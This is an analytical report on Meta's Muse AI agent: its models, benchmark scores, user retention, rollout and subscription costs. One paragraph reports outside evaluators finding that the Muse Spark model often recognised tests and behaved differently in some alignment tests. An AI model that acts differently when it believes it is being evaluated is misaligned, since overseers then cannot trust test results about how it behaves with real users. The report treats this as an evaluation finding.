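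Meta's planned private mode would not solve this problem, because it limits what the company can see but not what the company can change. The promise that independent directors will approve safety criteria addresses the problem more directly. But Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can elect and replace those directors, as Daly points out, so they can restrain him only as long as he accepts it.

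Open models are a better reply, because people can run them without Meta. Daly acknowledges that Meta released one alongside the essay under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, but he points out that Meta's earlier Llama models came with restrictions. Most people would still need a company to run an open model for them, so their freedom also depends on how easily they can switch agents.

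Zuckerberg's political and commercial arguments conflict here. If several companies offer good agents and people can switch without losing much, Meta has limited power over its users. But he expects Muse to improve as it learns about each user and as more Muses work together, and both would make leaving harder. Daly's objection therefore becomes more serious as the business plan succeeds.

Daly also accuses Zuckerberg of offering a false choice between a superintelligence that an elite controls and one that Meta distributes. Governments could require independent audits, make companies liable for harm or demand evidence before schools and hospitals use these systems, so that less depends on Zuckerberg's promises. Meta could still give everyone an agent under these rules, so they are better seen as conditions on his plan than as an alternative to it.

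### Six points of fact

Evidence cannot settle every part of this dispute, such as how much power any one company should have. But Meta and its doubters also disagree, or are likely to, about six matters of fact:

1. Whether Meta needs its own frontier models. They are expensive to build, and a company can also run an agent on a model that it buys from someone else.
2. Whether people will keep using Muse after they set up an account.
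3. Whether subscriptions can pay for the computing, including what free users consume.
4. Whether sellers will pay a fee when Muse buys from them, as Zuckerberg's revenue forecast assumes.
5. Whether Muse can stay apart from Meta's advertising, the business that would gain most from what Muse learns.
6. Whether the returns can cover the capital spending of 2026, counting advertising and leased computers as well as Muse.

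## Does Meta need its own frontier models?

Muse needs a model to run on, but Meta doesn't have to train it. Meta could pay a rival per token, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. Zuckerberg chose the most expensive option, training its own frontier models. In October 2025 he said he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. The evidence that Meta has good reasons to train its own models is stronger than the evidence that any of them need to be among the best in the world.

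### Rebuilding after Llama 4

Meta's earlier models, called Llama, were open-weight. The last of them, Llama 4, came out in April 2025, and most reviewers thought it a dud, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta later admitted that some of its published scores on standard benchmark tests came from specialised versions it had never released. The version it released did worse. Critics also accused Meta of training the model on the test questions, which a former Meta AI executive denied (Fortune, 2026).

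In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal and became its first chief AI officer, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. He and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival companies with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

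Wang was a 28-year-old start-up founder, while a company in Meta's position might have chosen a veteran researcher. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with current and former employees, describes early research problems and criticism of his experience, but also says that he had begun to get results. In March 2026 Meta set up a separate engineering group under Maher Saba, a vice president who reports to the chief technology officer, to supply the data that improves the models. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was trying to avoid relying on Wang alone.

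### Muse Spark

Wang's organisation spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods and released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, without making its weights public. Meta kept the model small so that it could test those methods before spending more on larger ones. It said Spark matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, and took less than a tenth of the computing power to train.

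Spark is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every step uses tokens. Meta penalised it during training for using too many. According to *Life After Llama*, the model at first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to compress its reasoning, and then lengthened it again to improve further. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete the company's Intelligence Index, about as many as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used 120 million. Using fewer tokens makes a model cheaper to run, which helps Meta because it plans to give an agent away.

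Spark came fourth on the index, which at the time combined ten tests of economically useful work. It scored 52, behind Gemini and GPT-5.4 at 57 each and Claude at 53. Spark did best on health questions, for which more than 1,000 physicians had helped prepare training data. It scored 42.8% on the HealthBench Hard test, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 40.1%. That score came from Meta's own testing, so after Llama 4 it deserves less trust than the index.

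Spark was weakest at the work agents do. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, ten points below GPT-5.4, and Meta listed "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows" among its gaps. Wang admitted to "rough edges" in the model's behaviour and said bigger models were on the way, according to the news site The Decoder.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta followed up and found early signs that this affected Spark's behaviour in a small number of alignment tests, but did not consider it a reason to delay the release. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave when handling someone's email.

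### Faster and cheaper versions

Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July and was much better at using tools. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, it passed 88.1% of tasks on MCP Atlas, a test of multi-step work with outside software, against 83.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Scale AI runs that test and Meta owns almost half of Scale, so the result needs support from other tests. JobBench, a test of office work, gives some support. Spark 1.1 scored 54.7% on it, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 48.4% but behind Fable 5 at 57.4%. Spark 1.1 still lagged behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on at least one coding test.

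On 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and people can run it on their own equipment. Hugging Face (2026) recommends it for private uses such as personal assistants and document analysis.

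Meta came closest to the top with Spark 1.3. Its strongest setting scored 62 on the Intelligence Index on 2 September, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). At first, only Meta's partners could use that setting, because Meta wanted to do more safety tests. The ranking quickly went out of date. According to the changelog in *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, Artificial Analysis published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and revised the index twice within the following four days.

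Meta was also working on its weakness in coding. It offered programmers a large discount on its coding product if they let it use their work to improve its models, and Wang told Axios that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of them accepted.

### Muse Wonder and its rivals

On 12 October Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Developers can pay for Wonder by the token, but only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool, can use Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) emphasises two abilities that a personal agent needs: recalling facts about the user when they become relevant and continuing with a difficult task when the first approach fails. Meta trained both models at Prometheus, a data centre that can draw about a gigawatt.

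Meta also reported, based on its own measurement, that Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than expected from Spark 1.3's record. Meta attributes this to the larger underlying model. Such an improvement would matter a great deal for Muse, because nobody can train an agent in advance for every errand.

Wonder Full's first independent scores were good. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that it got 56 on the Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5. Spark 1.3's score of 62 is not directly comparable because it comes from a different version of the index.

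Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index again. It based 60% of the new version on tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes it harder for developers to train models for them. Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50.

Wonder scored 44 on this version and cost $6.95 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence* (2026). The earlier score of 56 was for Wonder Full, so the 44 does not represent a drop for Meta. But Wonder is 14 points behind the leader, and it is the model that Meta says will "soon" power parts of Muse, starting with subscribers.

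In Meta's October results, Zuckerberg called Wonder "our first frontier model", though Artificial Analysis had already applied the term "frontier" to Spark in April. The term has no fixed threshold. Based on the November scores, Wonder is strong but some way behind the best models from three other companies.

### From Hatch to Muse

While the models were improving, Meta was building the agent under the code name Hatch. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta wanted a consumer version of the existing agent OpenClaw and aimed to have it in internal testing by the end of June. To train Hatch, Meta built simulated versions of websites such as DoorDash, Etsy, Yelp and Outlook, where an agent can practise tasks like ordering dinner thousands of times without placing real orders.

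At that stage Meta was reportedly training Hatch on Claude, a rival's model, and planned to move it to Muse Spark before release. Winsome Marketing's *Meta Is Building an AI Agent for 3 Billion People* attributes this to the Financial Times and The Information. The reports do not make clear what Claude did. If they are right, Meta could develop much of the product before its own model was ready, and it designed the agent so that the underlying model could be replaced.

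Wang's organisation was responsible for both parts. Axios described the agent as "long in development" when it launched in September, ten weeks after the target date for internal testing. By then Wang's researchers had spent the summer improving Spark at the multi-step work it had been weak at in April.

### The cost of paying a rival

Khan, the Morningstar analyst, made the main financial argument for Meta's own models after the company's third-quarter 2025 results. He wrote that running someone else's model at Meta's scale was "not economically feasible" and would noticeably reduce its profit margins. A company that trains its own model pays a large sum up front, then only for the computers that run it, instead of paying for more tokens with every new user.

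Muse Ember, a cheap model that Meta released in November, gives a rough idea of the difference. Ember scored 36 on the Intelligence Index at $0.14 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 got the same score at $0.41. If each Muse user gave the agent one such task a day, and Meta saved 27 cents per task by using Ember instead of Haiku, it would save about $1 billion a year with 10 million users. At that rate, it would take more than 14 years to save what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. With a billion users, it would take less than two months.

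These sums are only illustrative. Most errands are probably easier than the tasks in the index, Meta could negotiate a discount from Anthropic, and $0.14 is what Meta charges customers, which may be more or less than its own cost. Meta also still owns its stake in Scale, which is only part of what it has spent on its models. But the calculation shows why the number of users matters so much. Muse alone had far too few in October to justify training a model.

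Meta doesn't have to justify the models by Muse alone, because it also uses them in the Meta AI chatbot and sells other businesses access to them. It may also use them to sort the enormous amount of material that people post. Meta said the Muse models processed content at lower cost in offline evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains and $2.12 Billion in Negative Free Cash* (2026). Offline tests use stored data, so they show only a possible saving.

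Control is the other reason to avoid depending on a rival. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could raise prices, withdraw a model or change its behaviour, and Meta would have to adapt a product that handles its users' email and shopping. Meta can also train its own models for what its products need. It gave Spark a shopping mode and focused on image understanding, which is useful for glasses with cameras. Zuckerberg also wants agents to share their users' values rather than those of the company that built the model, which is hard to arrange with a competitor's model.

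### Bought tokens and open models

Meta's own accounts complicate this argument. Its costs rose 68% in the third quarter of 2026, to $51.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Operating Margin Halves as Costs Outpace Revenue Growth* (2026). The main reasons Meta gave were legal costs, infrastructure, renting other companies' cloud computers and payments for outside AI tokens, though it gave no figure for the tokens. A legal settlement over teenagers' mental health accounts for almost half of the $20.9 billion increase, and without it costs would still have risen by about 36%.

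So Meta has kept paying for other companies' models while training its own. Meta did not say what it used the tokens for, and the work may have had little to do with Muse. Staff could have been writing software, for example. The quarter also ended before Wonder came out, and the bill may shrink if employees can now do the same work with Meta's models. If the bill keeps growing, Meta will be paying for both a frontier laboratory and its rivals' products.

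The laboratory is costly whether or not people use Muse. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said in October 2025 that computing would be the largest cause of higher expenses in 2026, followed by pay for AI specialists. Not all of that computing is for training, but Meta has to keep training new models because rivals overtake a good one within weeks. Meta released four versions of Spark in five months and then needed Wonder.

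Open-weight models are the more serious alternative. Khan objects to the price of a rival's tokens, but Meta could run an open model in its own data centres without paying per token, and adapt it to its own products. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46 on the new index in October, two points more than Wonder, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Kimi's main open competitors, DeepSeek and GLM, are also Chinese. An American company that let a Chinese model read people's email and make purchases for them could expect trouble from politicians, and perhaps from users, even if the model ran entirely on American computers.

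Among cheap models, Meta's Ember is better than the alternatives. It beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 33 at $0.60 per task, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 28 at $0.58, for about a quarter of the price. Its main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21.1% of questions correctly on a test of facts, against 34.7% for Haiku 5.5, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. For an agent that can look things up on the web, declining does much less harm than inventing an answer.

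Ember also weakens the argument that Muse needs a frontier model. It cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder, and the two tied on AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's three tests of knowledge work. Wonder was clearly better over the whole index, and some subscribers will want it for difficult jobs, but a cheap model may be enough for ordinary errands.

Meta's best reason to keep building large models may therefore be that they help it make small ones. It says it will use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone who uses Muse, much as it distilled Glimmer from a larger model. A company that only buys access to a rival's model may not be allowed to train a competing model on that model's answers. But Meta could also distil small models from open ones, and it has not yet shown that using Wonder would produce better results.

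## Will people keep using Muse?

Meta's spending on models will pay off only if a very large number of people use Muse regularly. By early December 2026, three months after the launch, downloads were rising quickly and new users were more likely to come back than in September. This is a good start, but the best outside figures follow new users for only two weeks, so it is too early to tell whether they will keep using Muse.

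### Accounts and daily use

Zuckerberg's October figure of more than 10 million is a count of accounts. The Korea Daily's *Meta 3Q earnings* (2026) calls them users, but the count includes anyone who set up Muse in September and never opened it again.

He also told analysts that about 25% of the people who have set up Muse use it on any given day, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call on Eastmoney's site. Osmonbekov's article in Fortune changes this to a quarter who "use it daily", and the summary above the Chinese translation makes the same change.

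A quarter of Muse's 10 million users is 2.5 million people a day, but they may not be the same people each day. The same 2.5 million could use Muse daily while the other 7.5 million have given up, or a much larger group could use it only when they have an errand. If all 10 million still used it, each would do so about once every four days on average.

Leaked data suggests something in between. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, a few weeks after the launch, that more than 4 million people used Muse in some way at least once a week. If that number had not fallen by the time Zuckerberg spoke, the 2.5 million daily users were not the same people every day. The average weekly user would have used Muse about four days a week, or fewer if the weekly number had grown. That is frequent use for a new product, though most of these people had just installed it.

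In the same data, only a little over 3 million of the 4 million people counted as using Muse gave it a prompt during the week. The rest may have read a message from it or checked on a task that was already running. An agent that spends three days chasing a refund can be useful to someone who doesn't prompt it in that time, but a glance at an unwanted notification might also count as use. Zuckerberg's quarter could be based on either definition of use, giving a prompt or any interaction at all.

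He said Muse's early performance was more than twice as good as that of Threads. Osmonbekov's article puts this remark straight after the number of accounts, but the translation applies it to retention, the share of people who keep using a product. The translation must be right, because Threads gained 100 million sign-ups in its first five days in 2023 and Muse was far behind it on accounts.

Fewer than half of the people who signed up for Threads stayed for the first few weeks, so it is a low standard for retention. Threads still grew very large after Meta spent three years improving it and promoting it on Instagram. The comparison favors Muse, but the history of Threads also suggests that early retention is a poor guide to how a Meta product will eventually do.

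Zuckerberg added that retention improved the longer people had used Muse. Almost any product would show this pattern, since people who dislike it leave early and those it suits remain.

### Outside data up to December

Sensor Tower, which estimates how often people download and open apps, provides a check on Meta's numbers. By 1 October, people had downloaded the Muse app 5 million times, a level of uptake only 23 apps had reached before, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*.

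The Chinese financial site 金融界 published the newest estimates, from Sensor Tower and Morgan Stanley, on 8 December. Its *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026) puts downloads at about 260,000 a day in the first 30 days and about 510,000 a day in the most recent 30. At the earlier rate, Muse would have had about 11 million downloads by the October call, which fits Meta's figure for accounts.

About 70% of the recent downloads came from outside the United States. That leaves roughly 150,000 a day in the United States, well below the combined 260,000 a day in the United States and Canada in the first month. Many apps slow down after a heavily publicized launch, so the drop is no sign of failure. But total daily downloads nearly doubled because Meta launched Muse in new countries, and it has a limited number of countries left to add.

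The retention figures are more encouraging. They give the share of people who used Muse a certain number of days after they started:

| Days after starting | Muse, 20 September | Muse, 4 December | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | not given |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | not given |
| 7 | 30% | 45% | 43% |
| 14 | 23% | 37% | 38% |

People were no more likely in December to return to Muse the next day, but many more of them were still using it one and two weeks later. Meta may have improved the agent during those 75 days. The mix of users also changed as Muse reached new countries, and the later period included the Black Friday sales, when an agent that shops has more to do.

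Matching Facebook is less impressive than it sounds, because a figure of 37% means that almost two-thirds of new Muse users did not use it on the fourteenth day. It is still a good result for people trying something new, since many people who install Facebook today have had an account for years and are setting up a new phone. The share of September's users who still use Muse after six months would be a much better test, but Meta cannot know that before March 2027.

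Zuckerberg said in October that Muse Wonder had further improved answer quality, engagement and retention. Meta had released the model only nine days earlier, so his remark is probably based on small or short trials.

### Whether Muse finishes the job

People are unlikely to keep using an agent that often fails, and errands are easy to fail because they take many steps. If booking a trip takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes only about 60% of trips without a mistake. At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. A small improvement in the model can therefore make the agent seem much more dependable.

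The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman spent a week with Muse Charm, a pocket device for talking to the agent. Park (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Charm* that the device ordered food for him, booked a haircut, posted an Instagram Story and handled email, which are the everyday errands Meta built Muse for. One reviewer's week is far too little to establish how often Muse fails, and a reviewer is more patient with a new gadget than most people are.

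Users' willingness to connect other accounts is another sign of commitment. Zuckerberg said that Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, had never seen another service's connections produce so much traffic. Someone who has gone to the trouble of linking a bank account, an inbox and a calendar has more reason to stay than someone who has only tried a chat window. However, analysts heard Plaid's comment secondhand from Meta, without a figure.

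### From 10 million to a billion

Meta is building capacity for a billion users, a hundred times the number of accounts Muse had in October.

At 510,000 downloads a day, Muse would need a little over five years to gain the remaining 990 million, even if every download brought in a new person and nobody left. It has already made some progress, with about 23 million downloads in the first 30 days and the most recent 30 combined, not counting the four weeks or so between them. To reach a billion within a few years, Meta needs growth to keep accelerating.

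A billion accounts would also mean far fewer than a billion regular users. If a quarter of them used Muse on a given day, as in October, it would have 250 million daily users. To reach a billion daily users at that ratio, Muse would need 4 billion accounts, more than the number of people who use at least one of Meta's apps each day.

Morgan Stanley estimates that the eight countries where Muse was available before the EU launch have more than 700 million people online. The European Union has about 450 million inhabitants. Muse is only for adults, so Meta would have to sign up nearly every adult internet user in all these places to get close to a billion users. It will therefore also need large countries such as India and Indonesia.

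### WhatsApp and expansion abroad

In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) said it had built Muse "to work for billions of people worldwide" with no learning curve. WhatsApp is probably Meta's best route to those people, because many of them already open it every day and can try Muse there without installing another app. Counts of app downloads miss anyone who uses Muse only in WhatsApp, so they could understate its use in countries where most people communicate that way.

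Meta has expanded Muse gradually. AiSeek's *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan* (2026) dates the first launch outside North America to 23 October. Singapore, Mexico, Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom came next, before the EU.

The summary in 东方财富网 links Meta's delay in launching Muse worldwide partly to the high cost of the computing it needs. If computing capacity is the limit, the number of users depends as much on how many people Meta can serve as on how many want an agent.

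Muse also needs connections to local businesses. Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* that Meta had connected it to Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet for the British launch. In Japan, the company planned to extend the service in stages as it connected Muse to major domestic websites. A social network works in a new country almost as soon as Meta translates it, but an agent is much less useful if it cannot order from the local supermarket, so Meta has to repeat some of this work for every country.

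Distrust of Meta could also slow Muse down. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* that the British launch came amid concern about what personal data Muse might access.

### AI glasses and Muse Charm

Zuckerberg said on the October call that Muse would arrive on Meta's AI glasses in November. He expects an agent that people carry with them to become the most important part of such devices. Meta hopes to earn money from the software and does not aim to make much profit on the glasses.

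In Europe, Muse support for the glasses is either late or was never part of the November plan. According to Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*, Meta promised support for glasses "in the months ahead" when it launched Muse in the United Kingdom on 24 November, and did the same for the EU two weeks later. These promises don't show whether American owners got Muse on time.

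Muse Charm is further along. Meta opened orders on 1 December, with a launch set for 3 December, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026). Meta calls the $299 Charm the first device made for Muse. It has a small touchscreen that shows the Muse mascot, but people control it mainly by pressing a button and speaking. It also has two cameras and a battery that lasts up to 24 hours, and it needs a phone only for setup.

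The Charm's price includes a year of mobile data from Verizon, after which owners must pay for a plan to stay connected to the mobile network. Hale (2026) points out in *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299* that Meta has not published a price for the second year. Buyers cannot move the plan to another account. The subscription tied to the Charm is for mobile data, and the terms that Park describes do not require a paid Muse plan. Meta has not said what will still work over Wi-Fi if the owner stops paying.

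The Charm will do little to bring in new users. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* that people could at first buy it only by asking Muse to order it, so every early buyer already had the agent. Meta sells it only in the United States. Gurman, who called it "version zero of something bigger", found that it cannot make calls, needs a strong connection and adds little to Muse's smartwatch app.

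Devices similar to the Charm, Meta's $299 accessory, have done badly. The start-up Humane discontinued its wearable, voice-controlled AI pin in February 2025. Meta can afford a failure better than Humane could, and Muse works without the Charm. For the next few years, the free phone app and WhatsApp will affect the number of Muse users far more than the Charm will.

### Rival agents

The Rundown's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* asks how much room is left for a separate personal agent while OpenAI and Anthropic add similar abilities to their own assistants. OpenAI introduced agents called Dots in September 2026, the same month as Muse. OpenAI can offer agents to people who already use ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users before Muse existed. Those people don't have to install anything or get used to a new company. Muse and ChatGPT both have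 free versions, so Muse cannot win them over just by being free.

Google may be the harder competitor for everyday errands. It already runs the email and calendar services many people would want an agent to use, as well as the Android operating system on most of the world's phones. A Muse user has to connect Gmail first, and Google has to keep allowing the connection. Anthropic had the strongest model on the Intelligence Index this autumn, but it has no messaging app or phone operating system to reach people who are not already looking for an AI assistant.

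Meta's advantage is its reach among those people, some of whom already use its Meta AI chatbot. Zuckerberg said the time each person spends with Meta AI has doubled since the first Muse model arrived in April. If people are willing to use several agents, Muse only needs to be the best at some errands, such as shopping. If most people settle on one agent that knows their preferences and holds their logins, Meta has to reach them before they give that information to a competitor's agent.

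## Can subscriptions pay for the computing?

Meta wants Muse to spread quickly, but most new users pay nothing, and each of them uses computing power. Subscriptions can cover the cost only if free users are cheap to serve. If one account in twenty paid, subscription money would cover up to about $1.90 a month for each free account. Meta has not said how much it spends. Its prices for software developers suggest that a free user could easily cost more than $1.90 a month on Muse Spark, the model Muse launched with, and much less on Muse Ember, the cheap model Meta released in November.

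### The free, Power and Maximum plans

On launch day, Zuckerberg wrote that Muse would be "free to use for up to 100M tokens per week" (quoted in Samiadjie, *Meta Muse pricing*, 2026). Free users also get their own virtual machine and browser, so their agent can do the same kinds of work as a subscriber's. Meta calls its $20 plan Power and its $100 plan Maximum (TechRepublic, *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, 2026).

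Both paid plans raise the weekly limit. The Indian newspaper article *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives the limits as 500 million tokens for Power and 3 billion for Maximum, but adds that nobody had independently confirmed them. If the figures are right, Maximum provides six times as many tokens as Power for five times the price.

A hundred million tokens a week is a lot for one person. Samiadjie estimates that a single task takes between tens of thousands and a few million tokens. At a million each, a free user could give Muse 100 tasks a week. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* describes wasting tokens on "nothing in particular".

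Wang's prediction that the vast majority of people will need only the free plan therefore looks sound. But such a generous free plan gives people little reason to subscribe. Wang told Axios only that subscriptions from "real power users" would "help us cover" the computing costs, a much more modest aim than paying for everyone's computing.

The main change since launch is that Meta plans to give subscribers first access to Muse Wonder. This may sell more subscriptions than a higher token limit would, since people who never reach the free limit may still want a better agent. It would also make subscribers more expensive to serve, because Wonder cost about fifty times as much per task as Ember in independent tests.

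American prices were still $20 and $100 a month in November. Meta had not yet launched Muse in India, but The Hindu reported prices there of 1,799 and 8,999 rupees a month, according to the Free Press Journal. Meta had not confirmed these prices, which are only about 5% below the American prices converted to rupees, although most Indians earn far less than most Americans.

### What rivals charge

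Meta's $20 plan costs about the same as its rivals' basic paid plans. The technology writer Siegler quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, have plans for roughly $20 a month and more expensive ones for heavier users. Customers who exceed their limit pay for each additional token. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists four plans for individuals: Free, Pro, Max and Ultra.

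These companies often lose money on their heaviest users. *'The math doesn't work'* (Caswell, 2026) reports an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggesting that people who pay $200 a month for ChatGPT or Claude can use thousands of dollars' worth of computing. SemiAnalysis put the figure for a $200 Claude plan at up to $8,000, measured at the prices Anthropic charges developers.

The firm's October follow-up, *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026), describes subscriptions as highly subsidised but says they can still make sense as a way to win customers. By its rough estimate, subscriptions bring in only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue but still have a large effect on its profit margins.

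Anthropic can make up for this with the other nine-tenths of its revenue, which comes from customers who mostly pay for what they use. Meta can cover its losses on Muse with advertising. But its rivals' experience suggests that people who pay $100 a month may not be profitable, because those who use an agent constantly are the most likely to buy the biggest plan.

### Bidding for extra computing power

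The auction that Zuckerberg proposed in his August essay would replace fixed prices for extra computing power with constantly changing ones. Suppose Meta has room for three extra jobs in the next hour, and five people bid $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1. In one common kind of auction, the three highest bidders win and all pay the highest losing bid, which is $2. If only two people bid at three in the morning, both win and pay whatever minimum price Meta has set.

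Computing power suits this method because nobody can store it. Meta loses any hour that a chip sits idle, so selling that hour at a low price is better than not selling it. Much of an agent's work can also wait. For example, a user who wants cheaper car insurance by Friday could let Muse do the research on Tuesday night, when fewer people are bidding.

An auction would also address the cost of heavy users. Under a flat monthly fee, a subscriber who uses ten times as much computing as another pays the same, and Meta covers the extra cost. In an auction with a sensible minimum price, Meta would never sell an hour of computing for less than it cost to run.

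Zuckerberg's plan has drawbacks for both users and Meta, though. Users would not know in advance what a month of Muse would cost, and richer users could outbid poorer ones, as Daly objected in his reply to the essay. Meta would earn least when it had built too many data centres and most needed the money, because bidders would have little to compete over. Meta's present monthly plans are easier for a household to budget for.

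### Why an agent costs more than a chatbot

A chatbot usually answers a question by running its model once. It might read 2,000 tokens of conversation and write 500. eesel's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* lists Meta's developer rates as $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. At those rates, the answer would cost a developer about half a cent.

An agent has to run its model at every step. To buy a present, it opens a shop's page, reads it, chooses a link, reads the next page and so on. The model does not retain the earlier steps by itself, so the agent has to resend the instructions and everything that has happened so far each time. The model therefore has to process much more text in the later steps than in the early ones.

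Suppose an errand takes 20 steps. Muse starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and facts about the user, each step adds 5,000 tokens to the record, and the model writes 1,000 tokens per step. Over the errand, it reads 1.15 million tokens and writes 20,000. At Spark's full prices, this costs $1.52, more than 300 times as much as the chatbot's answer.

Meta can reduce the bill by caching, which means storing the result of processing a passage and reusing it when the passage appears again. It charges developers only $0.15 per million tokens for reused text. In the example, more than nine-tenths of the model's input is repeated, so caching brings the cost of the errand down to about 37 cents. That is still some 80 times the price of the chatbot's answer.

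The cost of an errand also rises faster than its length. At 40 steps, the model reads 4.3 million tokens and the errand costs $1.04 with caching, nearly three times as much as at 20 steps.

Some tasks involve far more than web pages. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in October that his own Muse coaches him in mixed martial arts. It takes still images from cameras in his gym, works out what he did wrong and has to tell him during the one-minute break between rounds. Muse wrote its own program to process the video. Zuckerberg never sees the code, but writing and running it uses Meta's computing power.

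Muse also works when nobody has asked it anything. Zuckerberg describes a "heartbeat" that regularly wakes the agent to check the user's goals and work on them, according to 龙's article *扎克伯格谈Muse* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Wang's Muse buys him an obscure tea from a farm in Taiwan or Japan every week. At night, the agent reviews what it has done and adds to its memory.

This background work could cost as much as the errands, whereas a chatbot costs almost nothing to run when nobody is using it. Meta has not published how often Muse runs in the background, but if it did so every half hour and read 10,000 tokens each time, it would read 14.4 million tokens a month. At Spark's prices, that would cost $18 without caching, or about $2 if Meta could cache all of it.

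Finally, Meta has to provide a virtual machine for each user, which takes up memory and storage, and some processing power while the browser is running. Meta can presumably suspend idle machines, but it must keep their contents because they include the user's data and logins. Chatbot users can share machines much more easily.

### What the token limits could cost

Meta's developer prices also allow a rough estimate of what its plans give away. With caching, the 20-step errand costs about 32 cents per million tokens on Spark and about 2 cents per million on Ember. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) gives Ember's other rates as $0.50 per million tokens written and $0.004 per million reused, for requests of up to 200,000 tokens.

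The table shows what each plan's full token limit would cost a developer in a month if all the work resembled that errand.

| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly limit | Monthly value on Spark | Monthly value on Ember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 100 million tokens | about $140 | about $9 |
| Power | $20 | 500 million tokens | about $690 | about $46 |
| Maximum | $100 | 3 billion tokens | about $4,100 | about $270 |

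Few people will use all of their tokens, since a free user would need to give Muse about 85 such errands a week to reach the limit. The prices also include whatever profit Meta makes from developers, so its own costs may be much lower. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the virtual machine.

Even so, the table shows that profit depends heavily on subscribers leaving most of their tokens unused. On Ember, a Power subscriber would use up the $20 after a little under half of the allowance. On Spark, someone who subscribed because 100 million tokens a week was not enough would cost at least $140 a month at developer prices. A subscriber who pays for Wonder and uses Muse for an occasional errand might be profitable, but one who pays for more tokens and uses them probably is not.

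Meta's discounts make its costs harder to estimate. The investor Tunguz calculated that developers doing agent work without caching pay Meta $1.35 per million tokens, or about 10 cents if they let Meta use their data. Tunguz interprets this discount of more than 90% as the value Meta places on the data. Computing may instead cost Meta far less than $1.35, with the full price including a large profit.

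Muse's free users may also compensate Meta with their data. By default, Meta can use what they ask its models, though users can turn this off. Their data is probably worth much less per token than developers' data, because most of the tokens an agent reads come from web pages that Meta could have collected anyway.

### Whether costs can fall tenfold

Muse is costly to run, but Zuckerberg expects it to become more than ten times as efficient within a year. According to Eastmoney's translation of the October call, he also said Muse could become highly profitable within several years if costs then kept falling quickly, which he considered very likely. Large profits therefore depend on further cost reductions after the first year's gain, and on revenue growth.

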